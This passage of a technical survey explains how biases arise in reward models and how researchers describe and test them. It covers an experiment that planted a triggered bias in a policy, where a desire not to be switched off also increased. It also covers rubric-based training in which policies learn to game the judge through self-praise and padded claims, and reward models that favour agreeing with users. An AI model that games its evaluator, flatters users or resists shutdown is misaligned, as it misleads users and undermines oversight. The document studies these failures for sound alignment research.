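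Trained policies show a related effect. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose what someone should say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with two algorithms. In every combination, Qwen put more weight than Llama on being informative. The choice of dataset shifted both models but did not make them converge. In the reinforcement learning runs, both policies also had the same reward model, so the difference must have come from the policies' own starting points, which the KL penalty helps to preserve. The answers were multiple-choice, so this is not evidence about free text.

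If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same model family, the policy may therefore acquire that family's leanings twice, once from its starting probabilities and once from the reward. Christian and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models, so whether the agency and communion preferences affect a trained policy's behavior remains untested.

### When a bias travels with quality

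The policy itself often generates the answers that annotators compare. If its better answers share some irrelevant trait, annotators who judge only quality will keep choosing answers with that trait. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy with this property to see how training would affect it. Despite the name, the effect doesn't require the policy to intend to interfere.

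The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond in two ways when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half of its answers were meant to be accurate and safe but to mention "AI" repeatedly. The rest were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. The researchers then built preference data in the usual way. They had the model write four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, used GPT-4.1 to rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst.

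In 41.2% of the pairs, only the chosen answer contained the keyword "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Twenty human participants produced nearly the same imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. When GPT-4.1 compared two versions of an answer with otherwise similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The labels were reasonable judgements of quality, yet the reward model trained on them preferred the version with the keyword in 76.9% of matched pairs.

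Before this training, 19% of the policy's answers to a general set of test prompts contained the keyword. Reinforcement learning and training directly on the pairs each raised the share to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it to 60%. Nine other biases also increased, including promotion of Coca-Cola, claims that women are superior to men, and expressions of a desire not to be switched off.

An unbiased reward model may not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tested four strong reward models that had not been trained on the policy's answers. In matched pairs, these models scored the version with "AI" higher only 13–30% of the time. Yet best-of-n sampling with each of them still increased the keyword's share, because the answers that contained it were better. One reward model gave those answers an average score of 6.4, compared with −0.1 for the others. The false assumption was that selecting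 for quality would not also select for other features, and a developer who tested only the reward model would miss it.

A biased reward model can also pass the bias to a policy that started without it, though the effect is smaller. The researchers trained two models in which the keyword had no link to quality, using reward models fitted to the biased pairs. At the checkpoint with the best answers, the keyword's share had risen from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other.

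Three methods for making reward models more robust did not solve the problem. InfoRM is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict the labels, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds pairs that combine answers to different prompts. The table shows the results when Hahm and colleagues trained on the biased pairs with each method. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's, with ties counting as half.

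| Method | Prefers keyword in matched pairs | Highest share of answers with keyword | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | Over 90% |

The methods that limited the keyword also limited the improvement in quality, as one would expect from the two-feature example. The keyword helps predict the labels, so InfoRM is unlikely to discard it, and averaging can't remove a preference that all the averaged models share.

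Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy reduced the bias more effectively. After several rounds, most pairs had the keyword in both answers, so it no longer explained which answer was preferred. By the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly during training, but quality also improved more slowly.

The main experiment is deliberately extreme, because the answers without the keyword were often harmful. When the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling still raised the keyword's share from 11% to 33%. When there was no difference in quality, the share did not rise. In another test, which mixed biased pairs into an ordinary dataset, the effect appeared once those pairs made up 5% of the data.

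All of these correlations were engineered, and Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces them. But they cite one possible natural case, an earlier finding that reward models trained to prefer truthful statements can show a political bias.

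## Describing in words what a reward model prefers

Hahm and colleagues could track the keyword "AI" because they had planted it themselves. Developers who work with ordinary preference data can test for known biases, such as a preference for long answers, but their reward model may also have preferences that nobody has thought of. Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that search preference data or reward scores for such preferences and describe them in plain language.

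### From a fixed list to proposed principles

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, still started with a fixed list of 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They had GPT-4 Turbo record which of these features each text in HH-RLHF contained, and then fitted

score = α + Σ β_f · x_f + error,

where x_f is 1 if the text has feature f and 0 otherwise, and α depends on the prompt. They call β_f the feature's imprint. It estimates how many points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same.

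One study compared two public reward models, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, as one would hope after training on data about harmless behaviour. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. However, this method can't find a preference for a feature that isn't on the list, and it can attribute the effect of an unlisted feature to a listed one that usually accompanies it.

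In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) look for a constitution, a short set of principles such as "select the more polite output", that lets an AI judge reproduce as many of the annotators' choices as possible. A language model sees one pair of outputs at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and suggests principles that would explain it. The method then groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, and checks which output in each pair fits each principle better. The best principles are those that agree with the annotators most often, after subtracting the number of times they disagree.

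To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the worrying ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. A principle that favours "overly lengthy" answers matched 57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. One that favours neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

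High agreement does not prove that the principles explain the annotators' choices, because the judge's own preferences may already match theirs. On one dataset, GPT-4o as the judge agreed with the annotators about equally often with and without a constitution. To separate the two influences, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels and generated new constitutions from them. The judge agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one, so the written principles clearly made a difference here.

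### Finding features before naming them

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find patterns in the data and then use a language model to name them. They call a feature a measurable preference if it differs between the paired answers, and an expressed preference if it predicts which answer annotators chose. For example, if both answers to every medical question recommend a pharmacist, that advice isn't a measurable preference, because the labels can't show whether annotators value it.

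The method has five steps:

1. Turn both answers into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent a text's content, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. A sparse one may use only a few of its features for each input, so each feature tends to capture one recurring pattern. This one has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
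3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature has a large value, and have it describe how the answers differ, for instance "uses emojis".
4. Test the description's fidelity. Another language model reads the description and marks which answer it fits better in each of 300 other pairs. Fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Drop any feature whose correlation is not statistically significant.
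5. Estimate how each remaining feature is related to the annotators' choices.

The last step uses the regression

P(A over B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Length has its own term because annotators often prefer longer answers. Without it, "uses headings" could get credit for the length of answers that have headings. The same problem remains for everything else that the formula leaves out.

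The first four steps don't use the labels, so developers can check what a dataset can measure before they pay anyone to label it. PRISM and Community Alignment show why this is useful. Both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or the environment.

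Several checks suggest that the features are real patterns. Two runs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds found similar features. In Community Alignment, 60% of the annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

The verbal descriptions are less precise than they sound. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the fidelity test, and the mean correlation was only 0.33. In Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, the feature "refuses user's request" occurs in 16% of pairs, but an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. The feature probably covers a wider range of answers than its description suggests.

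### What annotators preferred in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. The table shows some of the features they found. The third column gives the change in an answer's predicted win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
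|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

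The HH-RLHF result for uncertainty resembles the assumption that confident medical answers are better. Annotators may reasonably have disliked evasive answers to simple questions, but a reward model could learn from their labels to penalise all uncertainty, including a justified "It depends on the tablets".

When the researchers read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The annotators' choices made sense for the prompts they saw, but a reward model might apply the same penalty when someone asks how to reduce the environmental impact of a holiday.

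Preferences also conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single score has to combine conflicting preferences. People within one dataset can disagree too. Community Alignment as a whole strongly favours lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs.

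The preference against refusals in LMArena has clearer safety implications. In pairs where the refusal feature was strong, one answer typically declined a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. Annotators overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. A separate preference for sexual content remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain it.

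To test whether these pairs affect a reward model, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B with and without the swaps. The model trained on the original labels was right on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. The model trained with 1,000 labels swapped was right on 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

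This is good evidence that the method found labels that affected the reward model. However, Movva and colleagues did not train a policy on either version, and the safer reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Swapping the labels also replaces the users' judgement with the developer's. That seems justified for instructions that would help someone commit a crime, but much less so for preferences between lists and paragraphs.

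### What the descriptions leave out

Movva and colleagues also measured how well the features predict the annotators' choices. They used AUC, here the chance that a predictor gives a higher value to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 93% for LMArena to 30% for HH-RLHF.

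The researchers calculated the 67% from the features' numerical values. Someone who had only the verbal descriptions would presumably predict the choices less well, because the descriptions are only modestly faithful to the features.

The missing part could also include something important. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. If we applied the method to the ibuprofen answers, we might well find that annotators prefer confidence, but we probably wouldn't learn whether they prefer confident answers even when those are wrong.

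Rare features are also easy to miss because they barely affect a description's overall accuracy. Suppose 1% of pairs contain an answer with a dangerously high dose, and annotators always choose that answer because it looks precise. A description that omits this preference and guesses on those pairs loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

A complete description of the labels would not fully describe the reward model, which can also get preferences from its base model. Gemma-based models, for example, prefer words about love and friendship because of their base model, and this preference may not appear in the labels.

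### ARGO: searching for a rubric that matches the scores

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe the reward model directly. They work at OpenAI, and their method, called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), searches for a written rubric that makes an AI judge agree with a reward model. It looks for the rubric that minimises

average of KL(P_RM(A over B) ‖ P_judge(A over B, given the rubric)),

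where P_RM is the probability that the reward model assigns to A winning, and P_judge is the judge's probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance. The KL divergence is zero if the judge also says 73%, 0.04 if it says 60%, 0.11 if it says 50%, and 0.46 if it says 27%. A rubric therefore has to match how strong the preferences are as well as which answer wins.

A language model learns to write such rubrics by reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

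1. The model writes a set of candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme.
2. An AI judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and ARGO measures how closely the results match the reward model's preferences.
3. A training update makes rubrics like the best ones more likely.
4. ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the model's instructions according to what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models trained on the preferences of different groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users. Population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

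For population A, a top-scoring rubric ranked relevance and concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy. It described concrete results as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." According to the rubric, the reward model seemed to prefer answers that confidently confirm the user's premise, and might penalise refusals to guess. The population B rubric favoured answers that gave exactly what the user asked for, with few extras, and penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. On the ibuprofen question, a judge using the first rubric might well choose "Yes, at the usual dose", while one using the second might prefer an answer that asks which tablets the person takes.

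Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on population A's preferences could make a model more flattering, as happened with GPT-4o. But the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the rubrics don't isolate differences between the people.

A third reward model judged the appearance of web pages. Its rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons. A developer can act on this without settling difficult questions about values, for instance by adding a separate test that clicks the buttons.

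On population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, making its preferences easier to capture. If they tested each rubric on the same kind of labels it was trained on, part of the gap could be because individual users' choices are harder to predict than the reward model's.

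Even at 76% agreement, the judge disagrees with the reward model on about a quarter of pairs. It might have agreed on many of the others without a rubric, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Findeis and colleagues. Measuring how much the rubric contributes would require running the same judge without the rubric.

The form of the rubric also depends on the judge. For population B, early rubrics had complicated rules that capped the total score when an answer broke a particular requirement. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better. The reward model had not changed, so the simpler rubrics may just have been easier for the judge to apply.

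Sodhi and colleagues mention two further limits. ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse when, for example, sales reports and legal documents need different standards. It is also unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training on the edited version would produce a better policy.

### When a description predicts the score but is not its cause

If confidence and correctness always occur together, as in the earlier example, a rubric that favours either one matches the reward model equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data, and that their method can't show which principles the annotators used. Movva and colleagues add that a reward model can learn a feature that never influenced the annotators. A correlation in the labels is therefore worth investigating whatever its cause, but it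 doesn't show what the reward model learned.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe the behaviours that a reward model favoured. The descriptions predicted the reward model's preferences with 82–92% accuracy. Editing the answers provides stronger evidence than prediction, and only 38–48% of the described behaviours both raised the score when added to the worse answer and lowered it when removed from the better one. Imperfect rewriting may account for some of the failures.

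Some reward models have built-in descriptions of what they score. ArmoRM gives each answer 19 component scores, with names such as "ultrafeedback-honesty" and "code-readability", and a second network weights these scores according to the prompt. Treating the names as an explanation of the final score is risky, because the component scores come from a single layer fitted on top of the frozen body of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024).

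ArmoRM's honesty component is the combination of existing features that best predicted the honesty ratings in its training data. If the honest answers in that data were also more polite, the component may partly measure politeness. ArmoRM scores 89.0 on RewardBench overall, but this doesn't show that any single component measures what it is named for, because the network that weights the components can compensate for one that doesn't.

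To test whether a component measures the quality it is named after, developers need pairs of answers that differ in that quality and little else. In ordinary pairs, the better answer is often more accurate, clearer and more complete at the same time, so a component with the wrong name can still predict which answer wins. Conversely, a component that measures politeness perfectly will look useless on pairs where annotators cared only about accuracy.

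*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model, both built on Llama, and its ArmoRM results suggest that even a component's exact contribution to the score can be misleading. Each layer of such a network adds to a running total from which the score is calculated, so simple arithmetic can divide the score exactly among the network's parts. Nadaf compared these shares with the effect of replacing a part's activity on one answer with its activity on the other.

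The parts that contributed most to the score were not reliably the ones that affected it most when changed. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One likely reason is that other parts of the network can compensate for the change. A part that adds little to the score directly can also affect it by changing what later layers compute. Measuring a part's effect therefore requires an intervention, not just dividing the score into contributions. Nadaf tested layers rather than the 19 named scores, so this doesn't show that ArmoRM's names are wrong.

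### Letting people correct the description

When a method describes particular people's preferences, those people can check the description. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried this with models that predict one person's choices. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as humour or emotional depth for films. It then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the embedding direction that best matches those comparisons. With ten named dimensions, the preference model learns ten weights for each person instead of 4,096.

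The researchers tested this with 450 participants who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each participant made 20 choices. Some only made the choices. Others also saw three inferences after each choice, roughly of the form "you like emotional films", and could keep each one, remove it, or adjust it on a five-level scale.

The table gives accuracy gains in percentage points on choices the model had not seen. For participants who only made choices, the gain is over a model that used ten random directions; for the others, it is over a model that used the same named dimensions without their edits. The last two columns show how much participants preferred the summary that used their edits, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour that summary.

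| What participants did | Accuracy gain, dilemmas | Accuracy gain, films | Preference for summary, dilemmas | Preference for summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose only | +8.1 | +6.8 | – | – |
| Kept or removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Adjusted inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The ten directions along which the options differ most are a harder baseline to beat than random directions. The named dimensions predicted choices better than those ten directions for dilemmas and about equally well for films, so making the model readable did not make it less accurate.

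People who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the edited summaries, but their edits did not improve the model's predictions. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers tuned the settings for the accuracy figures afterwards, while participants saw summaries made with the original settings. Still, people's approval of a description is weak evidence that it is accurate. This fits the earlier experiment in which people defended answers they had rejected.

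Wojtowicz and colleagues also generated 15 dimensions for language models' answers, including conciseness, structure and depth, but did not test them with people. These dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15–17% in the other domains, so the results for films and dilemmas may not carry over to chatbots. The dimensions don't necessarily miss something important, though, because much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences.

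### Training on a written rubric instead

Once developers have a good rubric, they could drop the reward model and train the policy on an AI judge's rubric scores. They could then read, debate and change the criteria. But the judge would still have to interpret them, and it has its own learned preferences.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

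J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is noise. The biases may include a preference for long answers, for flattery, or for answers that certify their own quality. Training raises J, and it can do so by raising B. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge gives 0.2 points more to the one that announces it has met every criterion. With β = 0.1, training multiplies that answer's odds against the other by exp(2), or about 7, although the rubric never asked for self-praise.

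A judge may also fail to follow a rubric that conflicts with its own preferences. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the annotators' labels, GPT-4o followed the resulting constitutions fairly well. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when given the same constitutions, so a reader would have learned little from them about how it would judge.

The criteria can also contain assumptions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports how much judges disagreed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including certain content, and the trained model met 42.5% of these, up from 27.6%. It did worse on criteria about what an answer should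 avoid.

A model can meet more criteria of the first kind by writing longer answers with more claims, whether or not the claims are true. Some safety criteria are just as easy to satisfy. The answer "Yes, at the usual dose. Consult a healthcare provider before taking any medication" passes a check for recommending professional advice, but it doesn't warn the patient about their kidneys. The rubric's author assumed that an answer with this recommendation would also treat the risk seriously.

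Training on a rubric therefore moves some assumptions into how the judge interprets the criteria. Developers can look for these assumptions by scoring the same answers with a different judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this throughout training, using a stronger judge that the policy never trains on, and finds that policies learn to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

Its remedy is to randomly omit part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed set of criteria. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. This raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on a difficult health benchmark and 7% on a benchmark of research questions, and it narrowed the gap between the two judges. A bias that both judges share would not show up in that gap.

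## Testing a suspected preference with controlled edits

A developer who suspects that a reward model favours confident answers can edit an answer to sound more or less confident and see whether its score changes. This tests the reward model directly, so the developer does not have to infer its preference from the labels or a written description. However, it is hard to change an answer's confidence without changing anything else.

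### The basic test

The test starts with a statement of what a correct reward model should prefer. For the ibuprofen question, we might say that a hesitant, correct answer should score higher than a confident, wrong one. We then build counterfactual pairs, meaning pairs of answers that should differ in one feature only. Two features give four versions of an answer:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
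| Confident | "This can strain your kidneys." | "This can't strain your kidneys." |
| Hesitant | "I think this can strain your kidneys." | "I think this can't strain your kidneys." |

Comparing the two answers in a column shows the effect of confidence, and comparing the two in a row shows the effect of correctness. Comparing the hesitant, correct answer with the confident, wrong one shows whether confidence or correctness has more effect on the reward model's score. The pharmacists' labels discussed earlier lacked this last comparison.

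Next, the reward model scores both answers in each pair, and we subtract one score from the other, which cancels any bonus that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the confident version scores 0.3 points higher on average over 200 questions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5 / √200 = 0.106, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero and probably not due to chance. With β = 0.1, a 0.3-point lead multiplies the odds of the confident version by about 20.

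Confidence can affect a reward model's scores even when its average effect is near zero. The model might score confident answers higher on medical questions and lower on legal ones, so it helps to measure the effect separately for each kind of question.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Confident answers may also be shorter, clearer or more often correct than other answers. Comparing the average scores of the two groups in an existing dataset would take less work than editing answers, but it would not separate the effect of confidence from the effects of these other differences.

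Many researchers therefore have a language model rewrite each answer, instructing it to change only one feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how this goes wrong. They took film reviews and added typos to those that started with a vowel. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse, and scored the results with FsfairX, a public reward model built on Llama 3. The starting letter should not affect the score.

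One review that began with "It" and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o revise its rewrite to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them correctly shows that the opening vowel had no effect on this review's score.

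RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) does this for every answer in a dataset. If an answer starts out with the feature, the estimated effect is

R(rewritten without it, then with it again) − R(rewritten without it),

where R is the reward model's score. For an answer that starts out without the feature, the order of the rewrites is reversed. RATE averages these differences. It also reports the two groups separately, because adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it where it is present.

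To see why this works, suppose the score is a sum f(W, Z) + g(ξ). W is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, Z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, and ξ is everything it may change by accident, such as typos. Comparing an original that has the feature with a single rewrite gives

f(1, Z) − f(0, Z) + g(ξ) − g(ξ′),

where ξ′ is the state of the typos and so on after rewriting. The last two terms are the error. With two rewrites, g(ξ″) from the second rewrite takes the place of g(ξ). If the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions, g(ξ″) and g(ξ′) are equal on average and the error disappears.

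This argument assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they affect the score separately from the feature. In the ibuprofen example, the first assumption would probably fail. A language model that makes "Yes, at the usual dose" more cautious will add words and perhaps a warning about the kidneys, then remove them when it makes the answer confident again. The two rewrites then differ in length and content as well as caution, so rewriting a second time doesn't help. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites is subjective and suggest reading samples and adjusting the instructions.

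The RATE paper also describes a more objective check, strengthening the feature's correlation with something irrelevant to see whether the estimate changes. As the share of misspelled words increased, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages moved further from it.

The correction also matters for real reward models. On several models that did well on RewardBench, simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such averages. One of the models was designed to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including the preference for length, but its improvement on length was smaller when measured with RATE than it first appeared. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice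 for RATE cost only about $60.

### Five suspected biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined whether current reward models still have biases reported in older ones. They tested three models from the Skywork family (one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time), one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, from school mathematics to general knowledge.

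| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Loss of accuracy from hedging (points) | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |
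| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |

A test for length preference used three solutions to each mathematics problem, all written by Llama 3.1 8B: a wrong one averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a longer version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often at both lengths. DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the correct solution was short, so its 83.7% accuracy on long ones came from a preference for length. The four newer models had the opposite problem, and their accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points when the correct solution was long. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Each long solution was a single rewrite by a small model, so mistakes introduced in rewriting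 might explain part of the drop.

**Hedging.** This test avoids rewriting altogether. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an otherwise identical answer. They argue that a reward model that is competent at the task should rank the four versions in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong.

Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics, the Skywork model built on Llama scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version about as often when it could identify that answer (99.7%) as when it couldn't (98.6%). This preference for directness resembles the assumption about confident medical answers, but the test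 used a single fixed phrase, so we learn little about other ways of expressing doubt, such as explaining what the answer depends on.

To test for position bias, the researchers moved the correct option around in a list. In multiple-choice questions labelled A to D, DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics had a standard deviation of 28 points across the four positions. For the newer models, the figure ranged from 1 to 17 points depending on the subject. When the question listed the options in an ordinary sentence, DeBERTa tended to favour the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. The Skywork model built on Llama had a gap of 24 points between first and last place in mathematics but none on a set of reasoning tasks, so a developer who checked only one subject could miss the bias.

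**Agreement.** The researchers added "I think the answer is" and a suggestion to the user's question. They kept only questions for which the reward model had ranked the right answer first without a suggestion, because following the user is reasonable for a model that would otherwise be wrong. Even so, the models followed wrong suggestions 24–63% of the time. At least for DeBERTa, not all of this is deference. When the user suggested the right answer, DeBERTa still ranked it first only 60% of the time, so any change to the prompt seems to disrupt its rankings.

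**Model style.** The last test asks whether a reward model favours text that is typical of a particular language model. For a language model m, the researchers compute

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes),

which is higher the more predictable m finds the answer. They subtract the median of the same quantity for nine other language models, because some answers are predictable for every model. They then correlate the result with the reward over 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

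This is the weakest of the five tests because it involved no edits. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's might just be better. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B also had a higher correlation with the style of Llama 3.1 8B (0.17) than with that of Qwen3-8B (0.06), so the pattern doesn't look like a simple preference for related models.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without retraining. When a reward model reads an answer, its last layer before the score produces a list of numbers, the activation vector h. The researchers collect these vectors for answers with a feature (h⁺) and without it (h⁻), and compute the direction that separates them:

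p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻), scaled to length 1.

For hedging, the two groups are the same answers with and without the doubtful phrase. The researchers then subtract the part of each activation that lies along p:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

Setting α = 1 removes h's entire component along that direction. To correct for several features at once, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to each other.

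In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of the activations, r = w · h plus a constant. The new score is therefore

r_new = r − α (p · h)(w · p).

If an answer has a value of 2 along the hedging direction and that direction has a weight of −0.5 in the reward model, the correction adds 1 point to the answer's score. The correction depends only on how strongly the direction is present in the answer, not on whether the hedging was justified.

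This worked well for hedging, where the average loss of accuracy fell from 22.6 points to about zero. On MMLU, the Skywork model built on Llama now preferred the direct version of a correct answer 65% of the time when it could identify that answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't, which is roughly what we would want. On long mathematics solutions, accuracy rose by 8 to 19 points for three of the newer models and by a statistically insignificant 2 points for the Skywork model built on Llama. DeBERTa's accuracy on long solutions fell from 84% to 47%, as we would expect if it had been relying only on length. For position bias, DeBERTa's spread shrank from 28 points to 4, but some of the newer models barely changed.

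Removing the whole direction can be too much. In a related test, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and checked whether a reward model preferred higher levels on questions it could answer. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork model built on Llama. Removing half the direction left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

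The correction did not fix the preference for agreeing with the user. On MMLU, it reduced how often the Allen Institute's model followed wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced how often the model followed right suggestions, from 83% to 37%, because the formula subtracts the same amount for agreeing whether or not the user is right. A direction that singled out unjustified agreement would be better, but in most of the models, a linear classifier trained on the activations could barely distinguish it from justified agreement. Fein and colleagues also count model style among the preferences that the correction doesn't fix, because style is mixed up with the content of the answers and no single direction captures it.

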